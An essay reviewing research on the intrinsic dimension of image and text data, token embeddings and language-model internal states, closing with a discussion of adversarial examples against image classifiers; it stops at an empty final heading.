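A power law doesn't even require a manifold. Suppose a task consists of many unrelated facts, and a learner gets each one right after seeing it once. If the ith most common fact appears with frequency proportional to 1/i², the error after n examples falls roughly as 1/√n. The exponent α is then 0.5, so estimating the dimension as 4/α would give eight, although a list of unrelated facts has no dimension. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) attributes a toy model of this kind to Hutter, and presents a broader model in which the data have a well-defined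 dimension only when they form a connected whole.

Estimators of intrinsic dimension can make the mistake harder to notice. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Intrinsic dimension is undefined for this task, but estimators still return a plausible number for perturbed data.

### Natural images as a probability landscape

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) measured the dimension around individual photographs and concluded that it is too high to explain why images can be learned. They first trained a network to estimate probability density, which is higher where natural images are more concentrated.

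Their network takes a noisy image and the variance of its noise, and returns the logarithm of the density. As in a diffusion model, training adjusts the network so that small changes to the pixels change the density in the way a good denoiser implies. This alone can leave large errors. If two groups of images lie far apart with almost nothing in between, the network can be right about how the density changes within each group and still be wrong about which group is more common. Guth and colleagues therefore also train the network to predict how the density changes with the amount of noise. As the noise increases, the groups spread out and merge, which makes it possible to compare how common they are. Under very heavy noise, the images are almost indistinguishable from Gaussian noise, whose density has a simple formula, and this approximately fixes the overall scale of the density.

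They trained two such networks on separate sets of ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. With 100,000 pictures in each set, both networks assigned nearly the same density to any given picture. The networks might share errors, but they can't have simply memorized their training pictures. So 100,000 pictures were enough for a stable estimate of the whole density, which is generally harder to learn than a set of labels.

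To measure dimension, Guth and colleagues consider many noisy copies of an image x, each with noise of variance σ², and the best possible reconstruction x̂ of each copy. The effective dimension at x is

d_eff = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / σ².

For a picture of a single disc with slight noise added, the best denoiser leaves an error of about 4σ², so the effective dimension is four. This definition, based on denoising error, provably agrees with one based on how the density changes with noise, which is the idea behind FLIPD.

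Over a wide range of noise levels, some photographs had a very low effective dimension while others were close to the maximum of 4,096. Pictures of a small object on a blank background had low dimensions, and densely textured pictures stayed near the maximum even with fairly strong noise. Results at the smallest noise levels mean little, because image files store only 256 brightness levels and can't record finer differences.

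We can also calculate an average from the denoising errors that Guth and colleagues report for ImageNet. In the last column, we multiply the share of noise that remains by the 4,096 pixels of a greyscale picture.

| Standard deviation of the noise, in brightness levels out of 256 | Remaining error as a share of the noise | Average effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 8% | 320 |
| 8 | 27% | 1,100 |
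| 1.4 | 60% | 2,400 |
| 0.3 | 90% | 3,700 |

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because a trained network leaves more error than the best possible denoiser would. But with noise of eight brightness levels, the error would have to be about 26 times smaller to bring the average down to 43, Pope and colleagues' highest estimate for ImageNet. A modern denoiser seems unlikely to be that far from the optimum.

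### How many images are natural

Guth and colleagues also estimate that about 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible 64 by 64 greyscale pictures count as natural. Natural pictures therefore make up only about one in 10^4,680 of the total, but there are still far too many to list.

This count measures volume, so it doesn't determine the dimension. The count would be about the same if every pixel could independently take 18 of its 256 levels, which gives a set with all 4,096 dimensions, or if about 2,150 pixels could take any level and the rest never changed, which gives about 2,150.

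The count also includes fine texture. Two photographs of a gravel path count as different if a few stones have slightly different shades, even though hardly anyone would care. The number of scenes that people would describe differently must be far smaller.

The estimate also comes from averaging log probabilities over test images whose densities differ by a factor of up to about 10^14,000. Each textured picture is very improbable, but there are vastly more of them than smooth ones, so a set that included nearly all natural pictures would contain far more than 10^5,180.

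Guth and colleagues conclude that the dimensions "remain too high to explain how the curse of dimensionality may be lifted", and that natural images must have some additional regularity, which they don't identify. Their result supports Olah's claim about the set of images, but it doesn't show that a classifier has to deal with a thousand dimensions, since much of the texture may be irrelevant to the label.

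### Pieces of different dimension

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which is hard to reconcile with such large differences in dimension between photographs. Brown and colleagues propose that images lie on a union of manifolds that don't touch and can have different dimensions. For instance, a handwritten 1 can probably vary in fewer ways than an 8.

Brown and colleagues tested whether the manifolds are separate using generative models with continuous decoders, which can't produce separate groups of images without producing images in between. If a dataset's categories are separate, a set of models, one for each category, should do better than a single model trained on everything. They gave both approaches the same amount of computation and compared them using a score where lower is better. As a control, they trained another set of models on random subsets of the data.

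| Dataset | One model | One per random subset | One per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 23.7 | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 77.6 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 154.7 | 133.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 146.5 | 209.9 |

Separate models for each category did clearly better on three of the five datasets. The scores for SVHN varied too much between runs to show which approach was better, and Brown and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few pictures per category. They also found that the estimated dimension differed between categories in every dataset they examined except SVHN.

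The improvement might have another cause, since drawing only shoes is easier than drawing all kinds of clothing. Guth and colleagues also found evidence that natural images are connected. Lowering the contrast of a photograph makes it more probable in their model, all the way down to a uniform grey. Any photograph can therefore be changed into any other through a blank picture, without passing through improbable images. So whether the manifolds are separate depends partly on whether a nearly blank picture counts as realistic.

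Wang and Wang (2024) argue in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data* that the dimension of image data varies even within one connected piece. A CW complex is a set of pieces of different dimensions glued together along their edges, like a sheet of paper with a thread attached. They generated 50,000 pictures of a rectangle and a disc, with one number controlling each shape. The pictures vary in two ways when both shapes are visible, but in only one way, along a curve, when the disc covers the rectangle or a shape lies outside the frame. About 27 per cent of the pictures lay near these curves.

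The same thing happens when an object enters a photograph, as in Olah's example. Wang and Wang list other causes. A portrait may or may not include a beard, which can vary in its own ways. Deep shadow can hide an object, and a distant school bus may be only a few yellow pixels.

For real images, they measured how much local estimates of dimension vary within a category and divided this by the variation expected by chance on a smooth manifold. The ratio was close to 1 for random points on ellipsoids, but well above 1 for every category they tested in six image datasets. This is evidence against a smooth, evenly populated manifold, although sharp changes in density could also raise the ratio. They used 100 neighbours for each estimate, which is a fifth of the pictures in a CIFAR-100 category and too many to count as a small neighbourhood.

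Neither description makes enumeration much easier, because the piece with the most dimensions mostly determines how many pictures are needed. At ten steps per dimension, covering a thousand ten-dimensional pieces takes 10^13 pictures in total. Adding a single hundred-dimensional piece raises the total to about 10^100.

### Low dimension is not enough

In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) prove that data on a low-dimensional manifold can still be extremely hard to learn from. Their hard cases include curves, which have one dimension.

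An n-dimensional cube has 2^n corners, and a long enough curve can pass close to exponentially many of them. The outputs on one part of the curve don't help a learner predict the outputs at distant corners, so the problem is almost the same as learning from arbitrary strings of n zeros and ones. Learning some functions that small networks can compute then takes exponentially many steps. The proof covers a broad class of algorithms that learn from averages over the data, including standard models of gradient-based training. The result also holds for curves without sharp bends, as long as their reach grows more slowly than √n.

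Learning becomes feasible if the manifold is also small enough to cover with a reasonable number of samples. With the dimension fixed, the number needed is roughly proportional to the manifold's volume, which for a curve is its length, so an exponentially long curve needs exponentially many samples. Kiani and colleagues think real data probably fall between their easy and hard cases. Their proof concerns the hardest functions on specially constructed manifolds. It implies that low dimension alone wouldn't explain why photographs are easy to learn, but it doesn't imply that they are hard to learn.

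### Parts made of parts

One candidate for the missing regularity is hierarchical composition. A car has wheels, windows and doors, a wheel has a tyre and a rim, and each of these is made of edges and patches of colour. A network that has learned to recognize wheels can do so on any car, wherever the wheel appears in the image, so it doesn't need an example of every combination of wheels, doors and backgrounds.

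Cagnetta and colleagues study an artificial version of this, the random hierarchy model. It generates each example by replacing a label with a short group of high-level features, then replacing each of those with a group of lower-level features, and so on. Each replacement is drawn at random from several groups that are equivalent, like synonyms. The learner is given only the final string of symbols and the label.

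Suppose there are eight labels, eight symbols at each level, and eight equivalent pairs for each symbol. After five rounds of replacement, the string has 2^5 = 32 symbols, and there are 8^32, or about 8 × 10^28, possible strings. Cagnetta and colleagues find that a deep network needs a number of examples roughly equal to the number of labels times the number of equivalent groups raised to the number of levels. Here that is

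8 × 8^5 = 262,144.

A sixth round doubles the length of the string and raises the number of possible strings to about 6 × 10^57, but the network needs only eight times as many examples, or about two million. It succeeds by learning which groups are equivalent, level by level. For networks too shallow to do this, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the length of the string.

Objects in photographs move, overlap and change size, while the model's layout is fixed, so the model shows only that composition could make images learnable. Its strings are also discrete and have no intrinsic dimension in the usual sense. But the model clearly separates the number of examples a network needs from the number of inputs it can handle.

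### Learning without covering the manifold

A network can therefore learn from a million images even if nobody could list the images it will handle correctly. Testing its average accuracy doesn't require such a list either. If a network labels about 90 per cent of photographs correctly, a random sample of 10,000 will usually give an estimate within one percentage point of its true accuracy, whatever the dimension. But if it fails badly on a kind of photograph that makes up one in 100,000, the sample will probably contain no examples of that kind.

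The regularity that makes learning possible could also help people explain what the network has learned, if they can find it. Sharma and Kaplan's sum of three teachers has nine inputs, so a table with ten steps for each input would need a billion entries. If the student has learned to add three separate contributions, each depending on three inputs, three tables of a thousand entries each are enough. The learning curve suggests that such a shortcut exists, but researchers would have to look inside the network to find out which inputs belong together.

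## How the argument applies to language

Olah says the data manifold must be very high-dimensional for language as well as vision, but his only example is an object entering an image. Text needs its own argument because it can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which for GPT-2 has 50,257 entries. A writer can replace "dog" with "cat", but no token lies halfway between them. All texts up to a given length therefore form a finite set of separate points. Stored images also form a finite set, but they approximate a continuous family of images. Since texts don't approximate such a family, they don't form a manifold in the same sense.

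Researchers who write about a data manifold for language usually mean the vectors that a model computes from text. The model first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called its embedding. Each layer then updates the vector at every position using the vectors at other positions, which produces the model's internal states. Embeddings and internal states lie in a continuous space, so researchers can measure distances between them and apply the same estimators as for images.

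Olah's argument is about inputs, so for language it depends on the number of plausible texts. The published dimensions instead describe token embeddings, internal states or predictions, and are easy to confuse with the number of texts.

### Adding a clause

Adding a clause to a text is the closest counterpart to adding an object to an image. In "The dog slept on the porch", a writer can add "which had barked all night" after "dog", or "while the rain fell" at the end. Suppose a text has ten places that can each take any of nine clauses or none. There are 91 possible texts if at most one clause can be added, but 10^10 if the places can be filled independently. As with objects in a street, the number of possibilities grows exponentially only when the additions can occur together.

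The analogy fails for the path between the two versions. A photograph with a bicycle a quarter of the way into the frame is still realistic, but a sentence with a quarter of a clause in the middle is usually nonsense. An added clause also makes the text longer, so the old and new versions have different numbers of coordinates. There is therefore no direction from one version to the other along which to compute a gradient.

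A change of topic affects much of the remaining text, whereas adding a dog to a photograph can leave most of the other objects unchanged. If a story about a dog turns into one about a trial, judges and lawyers will probably appear in the sentences that follow. A text therefore involves fewer independent choices than it has words.

One can still measure how a text varies under small edits by having a model rewrite it. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) used GPT-2 to generate 3,000 variations of a text from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and turned each variation into a single vector of 768 numbers. The estimated dimension of these vectors rose with temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, but stayed around 20 even at high temperatures. With two other models, it ranged from 4 to 32. These estimates resemble a local intrinsic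 dimension, but they depend on which rewrites the model tends to produce and which differences between texts the vectors preserve.

### Counting plausible texts

Estimating the number of plausible texts does not require an embedding. In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next character of a passage from the characters before it. His results suggest that each character of English carries about one bit of information on average, which makes it as hard to predict as a coin toss. If each character were chosen uniformly at random from the 26 letters and the space, it would carry about 4.8 bits.

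A source that produces h bits per character has about

2^(h × N)

typical texts of N characters. Together they account for nearly all the probability, and each is about equally likely. At one bit per character, a 1,000-character text, which is a long paragraph, has about 2^1,000 or 10^301 typical versions. They are a tiny fraction of the 10^1,431 possible strings of letters and spaces. But a computer that ran a billion texts a second through a network could cover only about 2^55 in a year. That is enough for all typical texts of 55 characters, less than a line of print.

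In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured a similar rate. They ran the language model Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories and recorded the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The average negative log probability was 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. At three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, which implies between 10^278 and 10^371 typical texts of 1,000 characters. The true rate may be lower, because any error in the model's predictions raises the average.

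English text doesn't always carry one bit per character, however. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that for text from the internet, the number of bits per character kept falling as models saw more of the preceding text, even after about 10,000 characters. For poems it was higher and seemed to level off. A character late in a long document therefore multiplies the number of typical texts by a smaller factor than an early one does. But even at half a bit per character, there would be 10^150 typical texts of 1,000 characters, and the same computer would need about 3 × 10^133 years to go through them.

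The formula is also only approximate for passages this short, because it becomes exact only for very long texts from a source with stable statistics. In Zhong and colleagues' sample, the total information content varied substantially between stories. The count also treats paraphrases as different texts. If 100 words in a passage each have one equally good synonym, the passage has 2^100, or about 10^30, versions that say the same thing. Dividing 10^301 by 10^30 still leaves 10^271.

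At one bit per character, each extra character doubles the number of typical texts. The exponential growth behind Olah's argument therefore occurs in language too, but with the length of the text rather than with dimension. As with natural images, the number of typical texts doesn't determine a dimension, because grids with different numbers of axes can have equally many cells.

### The dimension of the vocabulary

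A table of token embeddings has one row per token, so the dimension of this set of points describes how the vocabulary is arranged, not how texts vary. Even the vocabulary may not form a manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r of each token. On a manifold, a plot of the logarithm of this count against log r should be a straight line whose slope is the dimension. If the slope changed significantly at some distance, they rejected the manifold hypothesis at that token.

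They also tested a looser hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall as r grows but not to rise, so the tokens may spread in more directions at short distances than at long ones. The table shows the rejections of the manifold hypothesis and the median slopes at short and long distances.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens with a rejection | Median dimension, short distances | Median dimension, long distances |
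|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand led to a rejection, but in principle one rejection is enough to rule out a manifold, because a manifold must look flat around every point. Three of the four models also failed the looser test at a few tokens. Some of these tokens have several meanings, such as "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb. Robinson and colleagues suggest that a word with two meanings may sit where two parts of the vocabulary meet.

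A change of slope is evidence against a manifold only at distances below the manifold's reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, the embeddings could still lie on a very sharply curved manifold. Whether or not there is a manifold, Robinson and colleagues expect a model's responses to be unstable when a prompt contains a token where the slope changes this way, but they leave experiments on this to future work.

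Their evidence from varying dimensions has since weakened. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, points out that embedding tables often contain a cluster of very short vectors near the origin. Suppose the other vectors have length ρ and point in many different directions. Two of them are typically about 1.4ρ apart, while each is only about ρ from every vector in the cluster. The nearest neighbours of these longer vectors therefore all come from the cluster and lie at almost the same distance, which makes an estimator return a high dimension.

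Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens before and after removing the shortest tenth of the vectors. The median dimension at short distances fell from 507 to 41, but the number of tokens for which the test rejected the manifold hypothesis fell only from three to two. So the high dimensions were mostly an artefact of the shortest vectors, but the few rejections were not, and Quemy doesn't explain them.

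The same cluster explains a trend that *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) found in the Pythia models, where the dimension rose from 25 at 410 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. Without the shortest vectors, Quemy gets 10 to 17 at every size. The correction is convincing because removing a random tenth of the vectors slightly raises the estimates instead of lowering them. The corrected values may still be somewhat low, since in his tests on artificial data a related method was accurate only up to about 15 dimensions.

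*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) responds to the rejections by assuming only that small neighbourhoods of embeddings lie near one or a few low-dimensional manifolds. The proposals for images by Brown and colleagues and by Wang and Wang are similar, and also allow pieces of different dimension.

### The dimension of internal states

In models that predict the next token, only the internal state at the last position can draw on the whole passage. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, recorded this state at every layer of five models with about seven billion parameters each. They used sequences of 20 tokens from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection, in batches of 10,000. Each state consists of 4,096 numbers. They estimated how many dimensions the states vary in by comparing each state's distance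 to its kth nearest neighbour with its distance to its 2kth, and chose k where the estimate was stable.

The estimates were in the tens at most layers and peaked in the middle of the network. For most models the peak began around layer 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. It did not appear in untrained networks and grew during training. At the peak, a small classifier also began to recover grammar and meaning from the states reasonably well. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the extra dimensions reflect the model's processing of language.

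*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found the peak again with 100-word sequences. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found peaks of about 19 to 22 dimensions in six models whose states have 768 to 2,048 numbers. However, Sharma and Kaplan had measured at least 90 dimensions in GPT-2, so agreement between papers that use similar estimators may be weak evidence of the true value.

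The choice of texts also affects the measured dimension. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared passages that end in a noun with passages that end in a preposition. With 10,000 passages of each kind, the noun passages had the higher dimension, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, the preposition passages had the higher dimension.

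Their explanation is that states for the same word tend to cluster together. If an estimator uses 128 neighbours and there are 400 passages for each word, all the neighbours can come from passages that end in the same word. The estimate then measures how much context changes that word's state. With 2,600 nouns there are fewer than four passages per noun, so nearly all the neighbours come from passages that end in other nouns, and the estimate measures the variety of the vocabulary. For a sample of N passages and k neighbours, the change from measuring context to measuring vocabulary should begin at N/k different words, or about 78 here. This prediction held at every value of k they tried, from 16 to 512. A dimension estimate for a model's states therefore means little unless the sample and the number of neighbours are also reported.

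### Texts with about ten dimensions

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, measured the dimension of one text at a time. They used RoBERTa, a model that reads the context on both sides of a token, to compute a vector for each token in passages of about 300 tokens. Each passage became a separate cloud of about 300 points.

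To find the cloud's dimension, they joined its points with the shortest possible network of straight lines. For n points spread over a d-dimensional shape, the length of this network grows as

n^(1 − 1/d).

Extra points on a line don't make the network much longer, while four times as many points on a flat sheet make it twice as long. Tulchinskii and colleagues measured the network's length for random subsets of each cloud and worked out d from how fast the length grew with the number of points.

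Human-written English had an average dimension between 9 and 10, whether it came from Wikipedia, Reddit stories or answers to questions. Text from GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and another model of that time had about 8, although this gap may not hold for current models. Chinese and Japanese texts had about 7, and *Counter Turing Test ($CT^2$)* (2024) reported 6 to 7 for Hindi. Random tokens gave the highest values, and a single repeated token the lowest. A different estimator, Levina and Bickel's, gave about 12 for the same English texts. According to *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025), results from different estimators are not directly comparable.

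Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024), in *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*, measured a language model's predictions instead of its internal states. At each position in a book, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. They treated each list of probabilities as a point and computed the distance between every pair, leaving out positions where one word had a probability of at least one half. The share of pairs closer than ε grew as ε^ν. The exponent ν, called the correlation dimension, averaged about 6.5 and ranged from 5.8 for German books to 7.3 for Japanese ones.

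Distinguishing predictions twice as finely would therefore reveal about 90 (2^6.5) times as many different contexts. But two passages can lead to the same prediction for the next word and still continue differently later, so Du and Tanaka-Ishii treat 6.5 as a lower bound on the dimension of the predictions for everything that follows. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) later found that the value settles near 6.5 as models get better at predicting text.

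### Few dimensions and very many texts

A dimension near ten is consistent with a count of 10^301, because it describes only how the tokens of one text are spread out. If each of 300 token vectors can lie anywhere on a ten-dimensional surface, specifying all of them takes 300 × 10 = 3,000 numbers. Realistic texts need fewer because their token vectors depend on one another, but a collection of texts can still vary in far more dimensions than the cloud of tokens from any one text.

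The state at the last position doesn't have to distinguish all texts either. The model uses it mainly to predict the next token, and two very different stories can both make "the" likely. The model can also use the states for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to store the whole passage in the last one. Giving each of 10^301 texts its own place in ten dimensions would require about 10^30 distinguishable steps along every axis.

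Shuffling the words of a text removes the constraints of grammar and meaning, so there are far more possible shuffled sequences than ordinary texts. If the dimension of a model's states tracked the number of possible inputs, shuffling should raise it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, shuffling lowered the dimension in the middle layers and removed the peak. In Du and Tanaka-Ishii's experiment, it doubled the correlation dimension to 13. Both experiments used the vectors that a model computes from text, but the dimension fell in one and rose in the other, so neither dimension can be used to measure the number of possible texts.

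The low estimates of dimension are therefore compatible with Olah's conclusion about language, although his picture of moving along a manifold doesn't apply to text. Counting plausible texts supports the conclusion better, because that argument holds over a wide range of entropy rates and doesn't require a manifold. However, it only rules out trying every text. If the estimates are roughly right, ten or twenty dimensions could still be a useful simplification for describing a model's internal states.

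## Whether behaviour on unrealistic inputs can be ignored

A complete description of what a network does on realistic inputs might still leave out behaviour that matters, because attackers can choose unrealistic inputs and the inputs a network receives in use can drift away from those it was trained on. The case for ignoring unrealistic inputs is that training doesn't determine what the network does on them and ordinary users never see that behaviour.

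### What training leaves untouched

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove an exact version of the claim about training for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a flat subspace of input space. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by its own list of weights, and every training step changes that list by a combination of training inputs. So if a pixel is black, with value zero, in every training picture, the weights attached to it keep the random values they had before training. The same is true of the weights along every direction perpendicular to the subspace.

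This is a good reason to leave such directions out of an account of what the network learned. A second network trained from a different random start would respond differently to the black pixel, and nothing in the data would explain the difference.

But the leftover weights are random rather than zero, so the network still responds to changes in those directions. Melamed and colleagues prove that if the unused dimensions sufficiently outnumber the first-layer neurons, and enough neurons are active, some change perpendicular to the data flips the network's label. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, though the size of the change differs. For inputs near the boundary between two classes, the change is small compared with the input.

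Starting from smaller weights, or shrinking all weights a little at each training step, reduces the problem. In an experiment on MNIST digits compressed to a 32-dimensional subspace, smaller initial weights in the first layer made it harder to change the network's label with perturbations that left the subspace, but had almost no effect on attacks within it. Two networks can therefore be about equally robust on the manifold but differ greatly in robustness off it.

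Photographs don't lie in a flat subspace, and Melamed and colleagues leave the case of curved manifolds open. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), which builds on their result, warns that fitting a flat subspace to curved data can wrongly include unused dimensions in the manifold.

### Inputs that someone chooses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. For images, the alteration is often too faint for people to notice. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) cites successful attacks on commercial image recognition services from Clarifai and Google. Training can accidentally leave flaws that no ordinary user would run into, but an attacker can still find them.

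Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, try to explain why such inputs are so easy to find. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all images to which the network assigns that class with high confidence:

{x : p(cat | x) > 0.9}

Here x is any image with pixel values between 0 and 1, realistic or not. To sample from this set, the method starts with an image of random noise and computes the direction in which a small change to the pixels most increases the probability of "cat". It takes a step in that direction, clips any values outside the range 0 to 1, and repeats until the probability passes 0.9.

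They measure the dimension of the resulting samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along D perpendicular directions, the principal components:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. Their other measure, TwoNN, uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. It underestimates high dimensions, so they treat its results for the networks as lower bounds.

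The table compares the images that networks assign to each class with natural images of that class. The two standard classifiers are accurate on ordinary photographs, but attacks succeed on all of those photographs.

| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, accepted images | Participation ratio, natural images | TwoNN, accepted images | TwoNN, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
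| Standard classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 | At least 500 | About 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | At least 412 | 21 |
| Standard classifier, ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 | – | – |
| CLIP, larger images | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 | At least 3,450 | About 45 |

The network CLIP scores how well an image matches a text. Salvatore and colleagues accept an image if its score is at least 0.6, which is strict because real photographs score only about 0.3 for a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat". As a control, they used the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The images accepted for it had about the same dimension as those for real descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and all of them looked like noise. The high dimension for the bedroom prompt therefore doesn't come from the variety of bedrooms.

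Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks are "exponentially misaligned" with people. They argue that the region a network classifies as "cat" fills so much of input space that every image, including every photograph of a dog, lies close to it.

If this account is right, networks that resist attacks should have regions of lower dimension. The researchers tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers. They measured resistance by robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension. The most robust had participation ratios of about 250 and TwoNN estimates of about 150, still far above the researchers' figures for natural images. In the most robust networks, the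 samples for a few classes were recognizable. One network with 71 per cent robust accuracy produced visible horses, dogs and deer, from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 respectively.

### What the noise contributes

All the samples began as noise, which already has the highest possible participation ratio. Every pixel value of the noise varies equally and independently, so the true ratio is D. With N samples, the measured ratio is slightly lower, about

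D / (1 + D/N).

For 3,072 values and a million samples, the number Salvatore and colleagues used in their checks, the formula gives 3,063, and they report about 3,060. For ImageNet, it gives about 131,000, and they report over 130,000. A rough calculation for TwoNN gives 450 to 500 for CIFAR-sized noise and about 3,500 for ImageNet-sized noise, compared with their lower bounds of 500 and 3,450. So for networks with no robustness, the measured dimension is essentially that of the starting noise. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a similar bias in measurements inside transformers, where evenly spread noise raises the participation ratio towards the ambient dimension.

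The noise survives because a small change is enough to make the networks classify the image as "cat". If the ascent had started from photographs of trucks and changed them equally little, the participation ratio would presumably have stayed close to that of the original photographs. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the ascent from natural images, but they report only the distance needed. It was slightly shorter than from noise, and networks that needed a large change from noise also needed a large change from natural images.

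The method itself produces some of the relation between dimension and robustness. In the most robust networks, the squared distance from the starting noise to an accepted image was about 600, more than the 512 that typically separates two random noise images. An ascent that long can replace most of the noise, which lowers the dimension. Robust networks are designed to resist small changes, so we would expect a longer ascent and a lower dimension even if dimension did not help cause adversarial examples.

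There is also a sense in which the dimension can't differ between networks. If a network's output changes continuously and it is 95 per cent confident in an image, it stays above 90 per cent for every sufficiently small change to the pixels. The region of images it classifies with more than 90 per cent confidence therefore has all 3,072 dimensions around each of its points, whether the network is robust or fragile. The images that people would call cats also form a set with 3,072 dimensions, because a slightly grainy photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Salvatore and colleagues compare everything a network would accept with only the photographs that exist, which makes the difference look larger than it would if they used everything people would accept.

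The size of the region matters as well as its dimension, as their own toy model illustrates. The model replaces the region with an ellipsoid at a random position and calculates its squared distance from a random image. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. But they chose radii between 6 and 30 to match the estimated volume of a real network's region. With a radius of 1 in every direction, their formula gives a squared distance of about 470 even for an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions.

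An earlier experiment is better evidence that these regions are large, because it didn't start from noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a training image of one class, chose a random flat slice of input space through it, and searched the slice for an image the network would assign to another class. In three dimensions, a random line will usually hit a plane but miss another line. By the same reasoning, if random slices with d dimensions reliably hit a region in a 3,072-dimensional space, the region has at least about 3,072 − d dimensions. For well-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, slices with fewer than about 70 dimensions were enough, which implies that the regions have more than 3,000 dimensions. Fort and colleagues found that starting from images from other distributions made no difference.

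This method measures how large the region looks from the starting image, so it also counts a low-dimensional region as high-dimensional if the region is large and close enough. This is a drawback for measuring dimension, but not for judging how easy it is to reach a wrong answer.

Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers. In the 2022 paper, networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. The later paper associates high dimension with vulnerability to deliberate attacks. These results don't contradict each other, because the papers measure dimension differently and consider different kinds of robustness, but they make it doubtful that lowering the dimension would improve a network in general.

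### The low figure for natural images

The participation ratio of about 10 for natural images doesn't depend on distances between neighbours, so it can't share the bias of estimates that do. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the ratio has its own strong bias when samples are small. But CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, enough that a true ratio of 10 would be underestimated by only about 0.02.

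Fort and colleagues report 260 for the same ratio and the same classes. The formula above can't give that value, because they also found that about 98 directions account for 90 per cent of the variance in a class, which limits the ratio to at most 98/0.9², or about 121. They probably calculated the ratio differently, and 10 is the more credible figure.

The few directions with the most variance, such as overall brightness, largely determine the ratio, and the rest barely affect it. For the ten-dimensional cloud that Kamkari and colleagues used to illustrate scale, the ratio is only 4, the number of directions with the largest variance. A ratio of 10 for photographs therefore doesn't rule out hundreds of smaller ways to vary.

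The TwoNN estimate of about 20 has the same bias as other nearest-neighbour estimates. Salvatore and colleagues say there are enough natural images for a reliable estimate, but this holds only if the true dimension is low. Guth and colleagues reported denoising errors which imply that photographs vary in about a quarter of the available dimensions at moderate noise, rather than in fewer than one in a hundred.

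So the factor of 300 between 3,060 and 10 comes mostly from how they sampled and measured. Ordinary classifiers can label an image that looks like noise as a cat with more than 90 per cent confidence, and almost any starting image is close to one they will mislabel. This finding doesn't depend on any estimate of dimension, and it is enough to show that behaviour on unrealistic inputs matters when an attacker is involved. Salvatore and colleagues expect the same of language models, where many gibberish sequences probably lead to any given next word, but they haven't measured it.

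### Failures that stay on the manifold

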